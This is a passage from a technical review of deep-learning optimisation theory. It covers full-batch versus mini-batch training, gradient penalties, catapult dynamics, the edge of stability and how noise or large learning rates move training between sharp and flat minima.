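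They tested this on a larger Wide-ResNet, training for 400 epochs and tuning the learning rate for each k. Accuracy fell from 93.5% with ordinary SGD to 88.8% with 16 repeats, even though repeating meant 16 times as many updates. It also fell when they held the number of updates fixed. On the clothing images, however, every k reached a similar accuracy at its own best learning rate. Accuracy there depended on the learning rate of the individual updates, as expected from the penalty.

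SVAG, which combines pairs of mini-batches, is harder to explain this way. It also divides the learning rate, which shrinks the full-gradient part of the penalty, yet it matched SGD's accuracy in most of its tests. If the penalty helps on those networks, the benefit probably doesn't come from the full-gradient part.

### Closing the gap with full-batch training

Geiping and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 with SGD as a strong baseline, using 300 epochs, a batch size of 128, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. The learning rate rose to 0.1 over the first five epochs and then fell gradually to zero. They then switched to full-batch gradient descent and changed the recipe one step at a time. Batch normalisation still worked on blocks of 128 images, but the blocks stayed the same throughout training, so they added no randomness.

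| Training | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch size 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Penalty over blocks of 128 added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same with blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The first full-batch run did badly mainly because it had hardly trained. A full-batch epoch is a single update, so the run made only 300 updates in 300 epochs, and its training loss was still 0.52, compared with 0.0017 for SGD. In the longer run, the learning rate rose to 0.4 over 400 updates and then fell slowly to 0.1. The loss kept jumping upwards and recovering, as often happens at the edge of stability. Gradient clipping removed most of this instability by scaling the full gradient down to a length of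 0.25 whenever it was longer, which amounts to lowering the learning rate where the loss is steep.

With clipping, the training loss fell to 0.0017, the same as SGD's. About 18 of the 20 missing percentage points were therefore due to optimisation. The remaining two were a difference in generalisation, because the two networks now fitted the training images equally well.

To close this last gap, Geiping and colleagues added the penalty, using the mini-batch formula of Smith, Dherin and colleagues computed over the fixed blocks, with the coefficient η/4 from the theory. At the original learning rate, accuracy rose to 94.70% with blocks of 128 and to 94.97% with blocks of 32. Doubling the peak learning rate to 0.8 then brought accuracy level with SGD. Without the penalty, the same doubling lowered accuracy from 93.85% to 93.75%. Doubling the learning rate also doubled the penalty's coefficient,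 which is proportional to it, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two changes helped.

We would learn little about SGD in particular from a penalty that improves any network. To check this, Geiping and colleagues added the same penalty to their SGD baseline. Accuracy rose only from 95.70% to 95.81%, as we would expect if SGD already has the benefit. The recipe also worked on other networks with almost no adjustment. Its accuracy was about 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than SGD's on two larger ResNets and a DenseNet, and half a point lower on VGG-16.

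These runs still involved randomness, because each image was randomly flipped and cropped every time it was used. Without this augmentation, the full-batch recipe reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its default settings and 90.07% with a doubled learning rate. To make training with augmentation fully deterministic, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image in advance and trained on this fixed dataset, which was ten times the original size. Full-batch training reached 95.11% in a single run, against 95.20% for SGD on the same images. Clipping and the penalty were again essential, since long full-batch training without them reached only 88.44%.

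This is good evidence that random sampling is not necessary for SGD-level accuracy on CIFAR-10. It does not prove that statistical models of training are wrong, because, as Geiping and colleagues note, even deterministic gradient descent may behave chaotically on the loss of a neural network, in which case a random process could still describe it well. The recipe is not meant for practical use. It takes ten times as many passes through the data as SGD, and the penalty needs a second gradient computation for every block.

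Simple artificial noise was a poor substitute for mini-batches. In the first full-batch setting, with only 300 updates, multiplicative noise raised accuracy from 75.42% to 79.25%, while additive noise lowered it to 61.41%. Li, Malladi and Arora got much better results with Gaussian noise whose covariance matched that of real sampling noise, so the poor results here probably have more to do with the kind of noise and the short training than with the use of artificial noise.

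### Does it matter how the mini-batches are drawn?

Much less drastic changes can also remove some of the randomness. Geiping and colleagues trained their SGD baseline in three ways:

- drawing mini-batches with replacement gave 95.70%
- reshuffling the images every epoch, without replacement, also gave 95.70%
- using the same mini-batches in the same order every epoch gave 95.25%

The third scheme uses augmentation but no random sampling after the start of training, and it still comes within half a point of the other two. The small loss seems to come from batch normalisation. When the mini-batches never change, batch normalisation always rescales each image with the same 127 others, which makes it easier for the network to rely on chance patterns in that grouping. Geiping and colleagues tested this by switching to group normalisation, which rescales each image independently of the others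 in its mini-batch. The fixed order then gave 94.44% and reshuffling 94.55%, a difference smaller than the spread between runs.

So SGD on this task needs mini-batches or a substitute for them, but the mini-batches do not seem to need to be random. This is consistent with the penalty, which depends on how the data are divided into batches, not on chance.

The equal results for sampling with and without replacement are harder to reconcile with it. When every mini-batch is drawn independently, any mini-batch can follow an update, including the same one again, so the average of Hⱼgᵢ is H∇L. The average path then contains only the full-gradient part of the penalty. Reshuffling adds the variance part, but its noise is weaker because it cancels over an epoch. The two schemes reached the same accuracy, which suggests either that the variance part and the stronger noise give the same benefit or that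 second-order theory misses what matters at these learning rates.

Other theoretical work also finds differences between the schemes. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* proves that reshuffled SGD behaves qualitatively differently from SGD with replacement because the mini-batches within an epoch never overlap. *Random Shuffling Beats SGD Only After Many Epochs on Ill-Conditioned Problems* (2021) compares how quickly SGD reduces the training error with replacement, with random reshuffling, and with single shuffling, which keeps one random order for all epochs, as in the third run above. Sampling without replacement often converges faster, but when curvature differs greatly between directions, the advantage appears only after many epochs. Both results are consistent with the equal accuracies, because methods that take different paths at different speeds can still classify new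 images equally well, and 300 epochs is enough for any of these schemes to fit CIFAR-10.

### Large batches with nothing to replace the noise

Smith, Elsen and De gave every batch size the same number of updates and its own best learning rate, and their results seem to support the opposite conclusion. Their design answers the objections that, in earlier comparisons, the learning rate might have suited only the small batches, and the large batches made fewer updates because the number of epochs was fixed. They trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with momentum, holding the learning rate constant for the first half of training and then halving it at regular intervals. For each learning rate they made 15 runs and averaged the best 12. Each run made 9,765 updates, equal to 200 epochs at a batch size of 1,024 (the paper's introduction gives 9,725, apparently a slip).

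| Batch size | Epochs | Test accuracy | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 93.5% | 0.232 |
| 2,048 | 400 | 94.9% | 0.058 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 94.6% | 0.017 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 92.5% | 0.019 |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 89.9% | 0.039 |

Accuracy at first improves with batch size, because runs with the smallest batches have not finished fitting the data. It then falls by five points between batch sizes of 2,048 and 32,768, even though the training loss is lower at 32,768 than at 2,048. Batch normalisation cannot be the cause, since it used groups of 64 images at every batch size. Overtraining is also an unlikely cause, because training for fewer updates at a batch size of 16,384 did not improve accuracy.

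The same pattern appears on other tasks, to varying degrees. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a larger Wide-ResNet fell from 80.2% at a batch size of 2,048 to 72.2% at 16,384. For a small language model trained on newspaper text, test perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) rose from 81.7 at a batch size of 64 to 92.2 at 256, although training perplexity improved. The effect was slight for a network that compresses and reconstructs handwritten digits.

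Smith, Elsen and De conclude that sampling noise can improve generalisation, but their best learning rates suggest that the noise scale is not the only thing that matters. The best effective learning rate, which allows for momentum, was 8 at a batch size of 2,048, 4 at 8,192 and 32 at 16,384. Dividing by the batch size gives noise scales of 1/256, 1/2,048 and 1/512. The noise scale fell eightfold between the first two batch sizes with hardly any change in accuracy, then rose fourfold between the last two while accuracy dropped by two points. If the noise scale alone determined accuracy, the ordering should have been different. The comparison is rough, though, because results at the largest batch sizes varied more between runs and the best learning rate was less certain.

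This experiment and the full-batch result can both be true because the experiments tested different things. Smith, Elsen and De changed the batch size and retuned the learning rate without adding anything to replace the lost noise, whereas Geiping and colleagues added a replacement. The results agree where the two recipes are most alike. With clipping but no penalty, full-batch training matched SGD's training loss but was still about two points less accurate. Sampling noise is therefore useful in ordinary training, but on CIFAR-10 other means can provide the same benefit.

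### What the small blocks concede

The full-batch recipe removes randomness but still accounts for differences between small groups of images. A penalty on the full gradient would contain only ‖∇L‖². Geiping and colleagues instead penalised the gradient of every block of 128 or 32 images, which puts back the variance part that ordinary full-batch training lacks. Smaller blocks worked slightly better, as expected if the variance part is the useful one, because it is inversely proportional to block size. The experiment is best read as reproducing the average effect that the theory attributes to mini-batches, without their randomness.

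In *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022) tested how much block size matters. They trained a ResNet-18 with a batch size of 5,120 as a stand-in for full-batch training and tried to match the accuracy of SGD with a batch size of 128. For each variant, they tuned the learning rate and the strength of the penalty.

| Training | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
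|---|---|---|
| Batch size 128 | 71.01% | 39.64% |
| Batch size 5,120 | 66.45% | 27.71% |
| 5,120, penalty over blocks of 128 | 70.22% | 37.78% |
| 5,120, penalty over blocks of 2,560 | 64.23% | 31.96% |

With small blocks, the penalty recovered most of the gap on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). With blocks of 2,560, it recovered about a third of the gap on Tiny-ImageNet and widened it on CIFAR-100. Barrett, Dherin and their colleagues had expected the benefit to disappear for large blocks, and it largely did, even though the strength of the penalty could be increased.

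In another variant of the penalty, Novack and colleagues replaced the true labels with labels drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. The gradient under these labels is zero on average, so this version leaves out the full-gradient part and penalises only a form of variance. With blocks of 128, it matched or slightly exceeded small-batch SGD on CIFAR-100 (71.19%) and Tiny-ImageNet (40.25%), matched it on house-number images, and came within about half a point of it on CIFAR-10. The variance part alone therefore seems to be enough, though drawing labels at random brings some noise back into training.

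Novack and colleagues also tried penalties that ignored the network's errors. They penalised how strongly the outputs depend on the parameters, weighting the classes equally or randomly, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 was no higher than in large-batch training without a penalty. The loss gradient gives more weight to examples that the network gets wrong, which may be why penalising it is effective.

Training without random sampling still benefits from a large learning rate. With the penalty and clipping in place, Geiping and colleagues reached 94.7% to 95.0% at a peak rate of 0.4, and 95.2% to 95.7% at 0.8 and 1.6. One long run of 40,000 updates at a rate of 0.08, with the penalty but without clipping, reached 92.19%. This was better than 3,000 unclipped updates at the usual rate (91.08%) but far below the full recipe. Lowering the rate also weakened the penalty tenfold, so we cannot tell from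 this run whether small, noiseless steps would generalise as well with the penalty at full strength.

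## How does a large learning rate push training out of a sharp minimum?

Full-batch training has no sampling noise, yet Geiping and colleagues still got better accuracy from it at larger learning rates. One possible reason is that long steps make sharp minima unstable. Take a loss with two valleys that meet at a ridge at x = 0.5:

f(x) = 12.5x² for x ≤ 0.5

f(x) = 2.5(x − 3)² − 12.5 for x > 0.5

The first valley has a sharp minimum at 0, with a curvature of 25, and the second has a flatter minimum at 3, with a curvature of 5. At a learning rate of 0.1, each update in the first valley multiplies the signed distance from the minimum by 1 − 0.1 × 25 = −1.5. A run that starts at 0.1 moves to −0.15, 0.23, −0.34 and then 0.51, just past the ridge between the valleys. In the second valley the factor is 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the run continues to 1.75, 2.38 and 2.69 and settles at 3. At a learning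 rate of 0.01, the factor in the first valley is 0.75, and a run from the same starting point settles at 0.

This example involves no noise. The sharp minimum is unstable at any learning rate above 2/25 = 0.08, while the flatter one remains stable up to 0.4. These limits depend only on curvature. The flatter minimum is also lower here, but the sharp one would be just as unstable if it were the lower of the two.

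### A theorem about escape

Mohtashami and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of parameters. Their Lemma 1 concerns a region M of diameter r around a local minimum x†, and a global minimum x* somewhere else. The conditions are:

- inside M the loss is steep, with ∇f(x)·(x − x†) ≥ μ†‖x − x†‖²
- around M the gradient points away from x*, so that descent leads towards it, with ∇f(x)·(x − x*) ≥ μ*‖x − x*‖²
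- around M the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, and everywhere by at most a larger constant L_global times that distance
- M is much sharper than its surroundings, with μ† > 2L²/μ*
- x† and x* are far apart compared with r
- the learning rate satisfies 2/μ† < η ≤ μ*/L²

Gradient descent that enters M then almost surely leaves it and reaches a point closer to x* than any point of M. By Theorem 1, if the conditions around M hold everywhere outside it, a run from a random starting point almost surely converges to x*. If η is below μ†/L_global², a run that starts inside M converges to x† instead.

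The proof follows the same steps as the example. Inside M, each update multiplies the squared distance from x† by at least 2ημ† − 3, which is greater than 1 when η exceeds 2/μ†. Once the parameters leave M, the next update brings them closer to x* than any point in M. Every later update brings them closer still, so they can't return to M.

With a curvature of 25 inside M and 5 outside, the conditions allow learning rates from 0.08 to 0.2. At η = 0.1, they require the two minima to be at least 7.8 times the diameter of M apart, assuming the gradient changes no faster anywhere else than it does inside M. Training escapes in the example even though the minima are closer than that, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

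Some of these conditions are doubtful for neural networks. The condition inside M requires the loss to be steep in every direction, but networks often have connected curves of minima along which the loss is flat. The condition around M requires the gradient to guide training towards one particular minimum. Mohtashami and colleagues cite work on two-layer networks in which a similar property holds in most but not all directions.

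They also give a counterexample that shows why the area around the minimum matters. If we replace the bottom of a wide parabola with a narrower one, gradient descent with a large learning rate repeatedly leaves the narrow part and comes back down into it, never converging. They do not claim that neural networks belong to their class of functions.

With long steps, training can also miss a bad region altogether. Theorem 2 gives a lower bound on the probability that a run from a random start never lands in a given region, and the bound is higher when the learning rate is larger or the region is smaller. But the estimated risk of landing there includes a factor of 2ᵈ, where d is the number of parameters, so for a network with millions of parameters the bound is informative only if the region is extremely small.

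### Raising the learning rate partway through training

To look for an escape from a sharp minimum in a real network, Mohtashami and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, using each mini-batch ten times in a row. They then ran full-batch gradient descent without momentum from the resulting parameters, at a learning rate of either 0.001 or 0.01.

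At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss spiked and then fell, and the parameters moved in a new direction. When the learning rate returned to 0.001 after 400 updates, training stayed on the new path. Sampling noise cannot explain this, because there was no sampling noise in the second stage.

A jump between basins would look like this, but so would a move to a flatter part of the same basin. The only evidence is the loss and a two-dimensional projection of the path, which can't show whether a ridge separated the two trajectories. Training for twenty epochs at a small learning rate may also stop well short of a minimum. Mohtashami and colleagues conjecture that training at a large rate constantly escapes from sharp regions, too quickly for each escape to produce a visible spike.

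### The catapult mechanism

A second valley isn't necessary for an escape. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, show this with a two-layer network simple enough to solve. It has n hidden units and no non-linearity, and it trains on one example with input 1 and target 0. With weight vectors u and v, its output is f = u·v/√n and its loss is f²/2. Define

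λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n

which equals the sharpness at any minimum. A gradient descent update changes the output and λ to

fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ + η²fₜ²/n) fₜ

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηλₜ − 4)

These equations are exact. The outcome depends on the initial value λ₀. If the network is wide and η is below 2/λ₀, the output shrinks to zero and λ hardly changes. If η is above 4/λ₀, the output and λ both grow and training diverges. If η is between these limits, the loss rises at first, but λ falls until training is stable at that learning rate. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect.

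The table shows one such run with n = 100, f₀ = 1, λ₀ = 2 and η = 1.5. The stability threshold 2/η is 1.33.

| Update | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 6.98 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 17.28 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 9.99 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

At first the output f roughly doubles with each update, while λ barely moves because its change is divided by n. After a number of updates proportional to log n, f² is comparable to n and λ drops quickly. Once λ is below the threshold, the loss falls sharply.

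The loss in this model is zero whenever u and v are perpendicular. These minima form a single connected set, and their sharpness varies. The catapult therefore moves training to a flatter part of the same set, not over a ridge into another basin.

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the predictions on wide networks trained with squared-error loss, and they held for both a fully connected network on handwritten digits and a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10. When the learning rate η was below 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial curvature, the curvature stayed constant early in training. At higher learning rates, the loss rose for fewer than ten updates while the curvature fell below 2/η. The maximum learning rate was higher than in the model, at about 12/λ₀ for networks with ReLU units, which set negative inputs to zero.

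Test accuracy was often best in the catapult range. This held for a small network trained on 512 digits with full-batch gradient descent, so the benefit did not require sampling noise. The CIFAR-10 results were mixed. When every run covered the same training time ηt, the Wide-ResNet did best above 2/λ₀, even when all runs finished at the same low learning rate. For a plain convolutional network, accuracy was flat across learning rates and showed no relation to curvature. The experiments did not use momentum or cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and they concern sharpness at the start of training, before the network has found a minimum.

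### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

In many runs the initial sharpness is too low for a catapult, but it rises during training. Under full-batch gradient descent it climbs towards 2/η, which Cohen and colleagues call progressive sharpening. The effect is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually falls again at the end of training.

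In one run by Cohen and colleagues, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, the parameters began to swing from side to side along the steepest direction after sharpness crossed the threshold of 200. Each swing went a little further than the last. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss noticeably, and it continued to fall. About 215 updates after the crossing, they were large enough to make the loss spike. Training then carried on at the edge of stability, without diverging or jumping to a flatter region and staying there. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this regime could be seen as an endless series of tiny catapults.

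They also tested whether the learning rate was holding sharpness down. After 6,000 updates at η = 2/200, they cut the learning rate to 2/300, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300. Sharpness started rising at once and stopped only when it reached the new threshold.

Avoiding the edge entirely is possible but slow. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, it would require a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 updates. At a learning rate of 0.16, which takes training to the edge, 329 updates were enough.

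### How swings bring sharpness down

On a parabola, swings that start to grow never stop. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why a neural network can recover. They start at a point where the sharpness S equals 2/η and track x, the displacement along the steepest direction, and y, the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η. The process has four stages.

1. Sharpness rises. While x is small, going downhill on the loss raises sharpness by ηα per update, where α = −∇L·∇S.
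2. The swings grow. Along the steepest direction the loss is roughly a parabola with curvature 2/η + y, so each update multiplies x by −(1 + ηy). When y is positive, x changes sign and grows.
3. The swings push sharpness down. A displacement of x adds about ½Sx² to the loss. This extra loss is smaller where the valley is flatter, so its gradient, ½x²∇S, pushes the parameters in that direction. Each update lowers sharpness by ηβx²/2, where β = ‖∇S‖². This outweighs the rise from the first stage once x is larger than √(2α/β).
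4. The swings shrink. When y becomes negative, the factor −(1 + ηy) is smaller than 1 in size. The swings die down, and sharpness can rise again.

Together, the stages give two equations:

xₜ₊₁ ≈ −(1 + ηyₜ) xₜ

yₜ₊₁ ≈ yₜ + η(α − βxₜ²/2)

The push in the third stage comes from the third derivative of the loss, which is zero for a parabola. The push depends on x², so its direction is the same on both sides of the valley.

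The parameters can still move freely in most other directions, so the loss keeps falling. Damian and colleagues prove that, under conditions they checked numerically, gradient descent stays close to the path of a constrained method that minimises the loss L(θ) while keeping the sharpness S(θ) ≤ 2/η. In experiments with two image classifiers and a small language network, their full equations predicted the loss, the sharpness and the distance from this path. After a few cycles, the swings settled at the balance point, where |x| = √(2α/β) and y = 0.

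Sampling noise strengthens a mechanism that gradient descent already has, and the same two equations yield the formula from *SGD at the Edge of Stability* for how far this lowers sharpness. Suppose sharpness settles ΔS below 2/η, and the noise has variance σᵤ² along the steepest direction. Each update then removes a fraction of about 2ηΔS from x² and adds η²σᵤ², so x² averages ησᵤ²/(2ΔS). Sharpness holds steady when this average equals 2α/β, which gives ΔS = ηβσᵤ²/(4α).

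The theory of Damian and colleagues covers only one unstable direction, whereas in practice several of the steepest directions reach the threshold one after another, and training then looks much more chaotic. The proof covers a limited number of updates and does not establish convergence to a solution of the constrained problem. The theory also assumes that sharpness rises in the first place. In some experiments, especially with logistic loss, the curvature varied too irregularly for the basic equations, so a more general version was needed.

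### Training mostly stays out of sharp regions

A minimum that gradient descent has reached at a constant learning rate is normally stable at that rate, or training would not have settled there. To leave it, training needs a higher learning rate or a push from noise. The catapult and the experiment of Mohtashami and colleagues both begin in a region that is too sharp for the learning rate, the catapult at initialisation and the experiment after a tenfold increase in the rate.

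A typical schedule starts with a large learning rate and lowers it later. Sharpness rises to 2/η while the loss is still high, and self-stabilisation then holds it there. Training therefore never enters the sharper regions that a small learning rate would allow, and never settles in a sharp minimum that it would have to escape. In the two-valley example, this is closer to avoiding the first valley than to climbing out of it.

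Lowering the learning rate raises the limit on sharpness, as in the run where Cohen and colleagues cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300. The original limit no longer applies after the cut, so any lasting effect of the large initial rate on sharpness must come from where training had taken the parameters by then. The effect did last in a mini-batch experiment by Andreyev and Beneventano, where sharpness rose again after the cut but levelled off lower than in a run that used the smaller rate throughout.

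### The limit takes effect early in training

An earlier theory predicted a similar limit for SGD. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, model the loss along the steepest direction as a parabola whose curvature differs between examples. If λ is the average curvature and s² its variance, SGD with batch size B and N training examples is stable in this direction when

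(1 − ηλ)² + η²s² (N − B)/(B(N − 1)) ≤ 1

With B = N, this reduces to λ ≤ 2/η. Smaller batches lower the limit. For example, if N is large and the standard deviation s is ten times the average λ, a batch size of 100 halves the limit. The break-even point is when training first reaches the limit. Under the model's assumptions, curvature grows until that point, and training does not enter sharper regions afterwards.

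The measurements broadly fit this. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, sharpness peaked at 26.27 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at 211.17 with 0.01. These peaks are close to the full-batch thresholds of 20 and 200, although Jastrzębski and colleagues estimated sharpness on only a small part of the training set. Sharpness peaked when the network classified about 60% of the training images correctly, long before it fitted them all.

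The large learning rate also made gradients more alike across examples. The largest eigenvalue of their covariance peaked at 0.68 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at 3.30 with 0.01. This complicates the claim that a large learning rate works by amplifying noise. At the same batch size, the noise added per unit of training time is proportional to the learning rate times the covariance. A tenfold increase in the learning rate would add ten times as much noise if the covariance stayed the same, but at these peak values it adds only about twice as much in the noisiest direction.

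Jastrzębski and colleagues saw the same pattern in gradient covariance in larger image and text networks, and in networks with batch normalisation. They left the pattern's effect on generalisation for future work. Cohen and colleagues point out that the simplified model seems to be quantitatively accurate only for full-batch training.

### The edge of stability with mini-batches

Under SGD, differences between mini-batches keep the parameters moving even near a flat minimum, so oscillations alone do not show that training has reached an edge of stability. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) makes the same point about persistent oscillations in the loss.

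Andreyev and Beneventano distinguish swings caused by noise from swings caused by curvature by changing the learning rate or batch size during training. If the swings come only from noise, a larger learning rate or a smaller batch makes them wider, and they soon settle again. If curvature causes them, the same change sets off a catapult, in which the loss surges before training stabilises. They saw catapults only when they made the change after batch sharpness, the average curvature of each mini-batch's loss along its own gradient, had reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The sharpness of the full training loss was below both the old and the new threshold, so it can't have triggered the catapults.

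They also compared SGD at a batch size of 16 with full-batch gradient descent plus artificial noise. Randomly reweighting the training examples kept sharpness well below 2/η, as SGD did, but adding Gaussian noise did not, whether the noise was equal in all directions or scaled separately for each parameter. Reweighting changes both the gradient and the curvature of the loss at each update, while Gaussian noise changes only the gradient. This supports the earlier suggestion that a substitute for SGD has to preserve the variation in curvature between mini-batches. The experiments cover only image classification, mainly at constant learning rates, and leave out momentum.

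### Why does training reach the edge?

The theories so far explain what stops sharpness from rising, but not why it rises. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, studied the period before sharpness stops rising by training the same networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers and a wide range of learning rates. Each run had 200,000 updates at a batch size of 4,096. To compare optimisers, they multiplied each learning rate by the optimiser's total gain, which is 10 for ordinary momentum of 0.9.

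On this scale, the optimisers gave almost identical results until close to the edge. At the lowest learning rates, sharpness ended below its initial value and the loss barely fell. At intermediate rates sharpness rose, and at high rates it followed the edge, at a level that depended on the optimiser. The curve before the edge had a different shape for each of the three types of network. Lee and Lee conclude that the model and the task cause progressive sharpening, while the optimiser determines where it stops.

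They also report that sharpening appears only above a certain learning rate, but short training times may partly explain this. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, 200,000 updates cover a training time ηt of only 0.02. The low-rate runs overlapped when plotted against ηt, so many of them may have been on the same path and stopped before sharpness rose.

Other work studies the edge of stability in simpler settings. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function on which gradient descent oscillates and then converges with sharpness just below 2/η. On many other simple functions that tolerate large learning rates, the final sharpness is much further below 2/η, as in the catapult table. They also observed that the training path can bifurcate, or split into branches. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient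 Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) uses the mathematics of these splits to study the edge.

Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, begin with the loss e⁻ᵖq², a valley that gets flatter as p increases. Its curvature across the valley floor is 2e⁻ᵖ, and gradient descent gives

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + η exp(−pₜ) qₜ²

qₜ₊₁ = (1 − 2η exp(−pₜ)) qₜ

If the valley is too sharp for the learning rate, q swings more and more widely. The wider swings push p forward faster, which flattens the valley until the swings die out. Nothing in this example makes the valley sharper again, so training does not return to the edge of stability.

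Tarmoun and colleagues extend this analysis to linear classifiers trained with logistic or cross-entropy loss on symmetric, linearly separable data. In this setting, curvature falls as the loss falls, the opposite of progressive sharpening. This also helps explain a result in *SGD with Large Learning Rates*, which proves that on separable data SGD stays stable with high probability once its cross-entropy loss is low enough.

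In this setting, gradient descent eventually turns towards the classifier that leaves the widest margin between the classes. Tarmoun and colleagues show that the unstable phase at large learning rates can enlarge sideways displacements. Some of these remain throughout training, so a finite run may end further from that classifier.

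## Does a longer noisy phase let training move between minima?

Overshooting can take training out of a minimum only if the minimum is too sharp for the learning rate, but sampling noise might move training even between basins that are stable at that rate. A simple explanation of learning-rate schedules would then be that a high rate keeps training moving between basins and lowering the rate makes it settle in one. A longer noisy phase would give training more time to find a good basin.

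### Finding out which basin training is in

In *Transient Learning Dynamics Drive Escape from Sharp Valleys in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this account on a small network with two hidden layers. They trained it on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, with a learning rate of 0.05 and a batch size of 50. At various points during the run, they copied the parameters and trained the copy with full-batch gradient descent at the same learning rate. Without mini-batch noise, the copy should settle at the bottom of whichever basin SGD had reached.

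To decide whether two copies had ended in the same basin, Yang and colleagues compared the test images that each one misclassified. They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of images that both copies get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. For example, if each copy misclassifies 100 images and 60 of those are shared, the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Reordering a network's neurons changes its parameters but not its errors, so it does not affect this measure.

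They also measured the training loss along the straight line between pairs of trained networks. A rise in loss between the endpoints is called a barrier. There was almost no barrier between two networks with a similarity of 0.95, and a large one between two with a similarity of 0.625. Over many pairs, a linear fit on similarity explained 64% of the variation in barrier height.

Copies taken very early, such as at update 20, ended in sharp minima with high test loss. Later copies ended in flatter minima with lower test loss. Copies taken after a certain point all ended in nearly the same place. Yang and colleagues call this point the freezing time and define it as the first update at which the training loss falls below 0.1.

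Yang and colleagues then trained networks from one starting point over a grid of settings, with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to the full 1,000 images. Each setting had 20 runs. More noise, from either a higher learning rate or a smaller batch, led to more varied endpoints, flatter minima and later freezing. To compare learning rates fairly, they measured freezing in training time ηt, not in updates.

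The best test accuracy also rose with noise, but accuracy varied little across the grid. The grid results for accuracy and flatness show the best of the 20 runs. This favours noisy settings, because more varied runs tend to have a better maximum even when their average is no higher. Yang and colleagues also plotted the full spread of results for different batch sizes at a learning rate of 0.05, and smaller batches did give flatter and more accurate networks.

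The evidence for freezing is weaker across the rest of the grid than in the main run, where the copies show directly that the endpoints stop changing near the freezing time. Elsewhere, the freezing time is only the time the loss takes to fall below 0.1. Noise alone keeps the loss higher, so noisy runs would cross that threshold later even if they never changed basin.

The copies also can't show whether SGD climbed over a barrier. While the loss is still high, a small step can move SGD into a different basin without raising the loss, and early changes of endpoint could come from such steps. The method also assumes that full-batch descent at a learning rate of 0.05 never changes basin itself.

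### Escape over a growing barrier

Yang and colleagues explain the freezing with a loss function of two parameters. As training moves along one parameter, the loss falls and a single valley splits into two equally deep valleys, one flatter than the other. As training continues, the ridge between them rises and both valleys become flatter.

In this model, the covariance of the noise is proportional to the Hessian, so the noise is stronger in the sharper valley. *A Walk with SGD* (Xing, Arpit and colleagues, 2018) gives some basis for this assumption. It derives a formula for the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss in which the gradient covariance is one term, and argues that the Hessian and the covariance are almost equal near a minimum.

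Let b be the height of the ridge above the valley floor, h the curvature across the valley, and ν the noise strength, which is proportional to η/B. When escapes are rare, the rate at which training reaches the ridge, per unit of training time, is about

k ≈ √(bh/(πν)) · exp(−b/(νh))

The escape rate depends most on its exponential factor. This factor is already small, and doubling the ridge height squares it, which makes escape much rarer. Higher curvature speeds up escape because the noise is stronger where curvature is higher.

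For example, at a learning rate of 0.01, the stability threshold is a curvature of 200. A sharp valley with curvature 20 and a flat one with curvature 10 are both stable, so only noise can take training out of them. The table gives the average number of updates needed to reach the ridge.

| Ridge height b | Noise ν | From the sharp valley | From the flat valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 590 | 120,000 |
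| 0.2 | 0.001 | 62,000 | 1.9 billion |
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 590 | 120,000 |

In the first row, training leaves the sharp valley about 200 times as quickly as the flat one, so it mostly ends up in the flat one. When the ridge is twice as high, training takes tens of thousands of updates to leave even the sharp valley. Halving the batch size doubles the noise and restores the original waiting times.

The last two rows also show why stronger noise can help in a run of limited length. With unlimited time, the weaker noise would favour the flat valley more strongly, because the waiting times differ by a factor of 31,000 instead of 210. But if a run of 10,000 updates starts in the sharp valley with a ridge height of 0.2, it has only about a 15% chance of reaching the ridge under the weaker noise, and is almost certain to reach it under the stronger noise. Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger noise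 helps by keeping escape possible for longer, even though it makes training less selective at any given moment.

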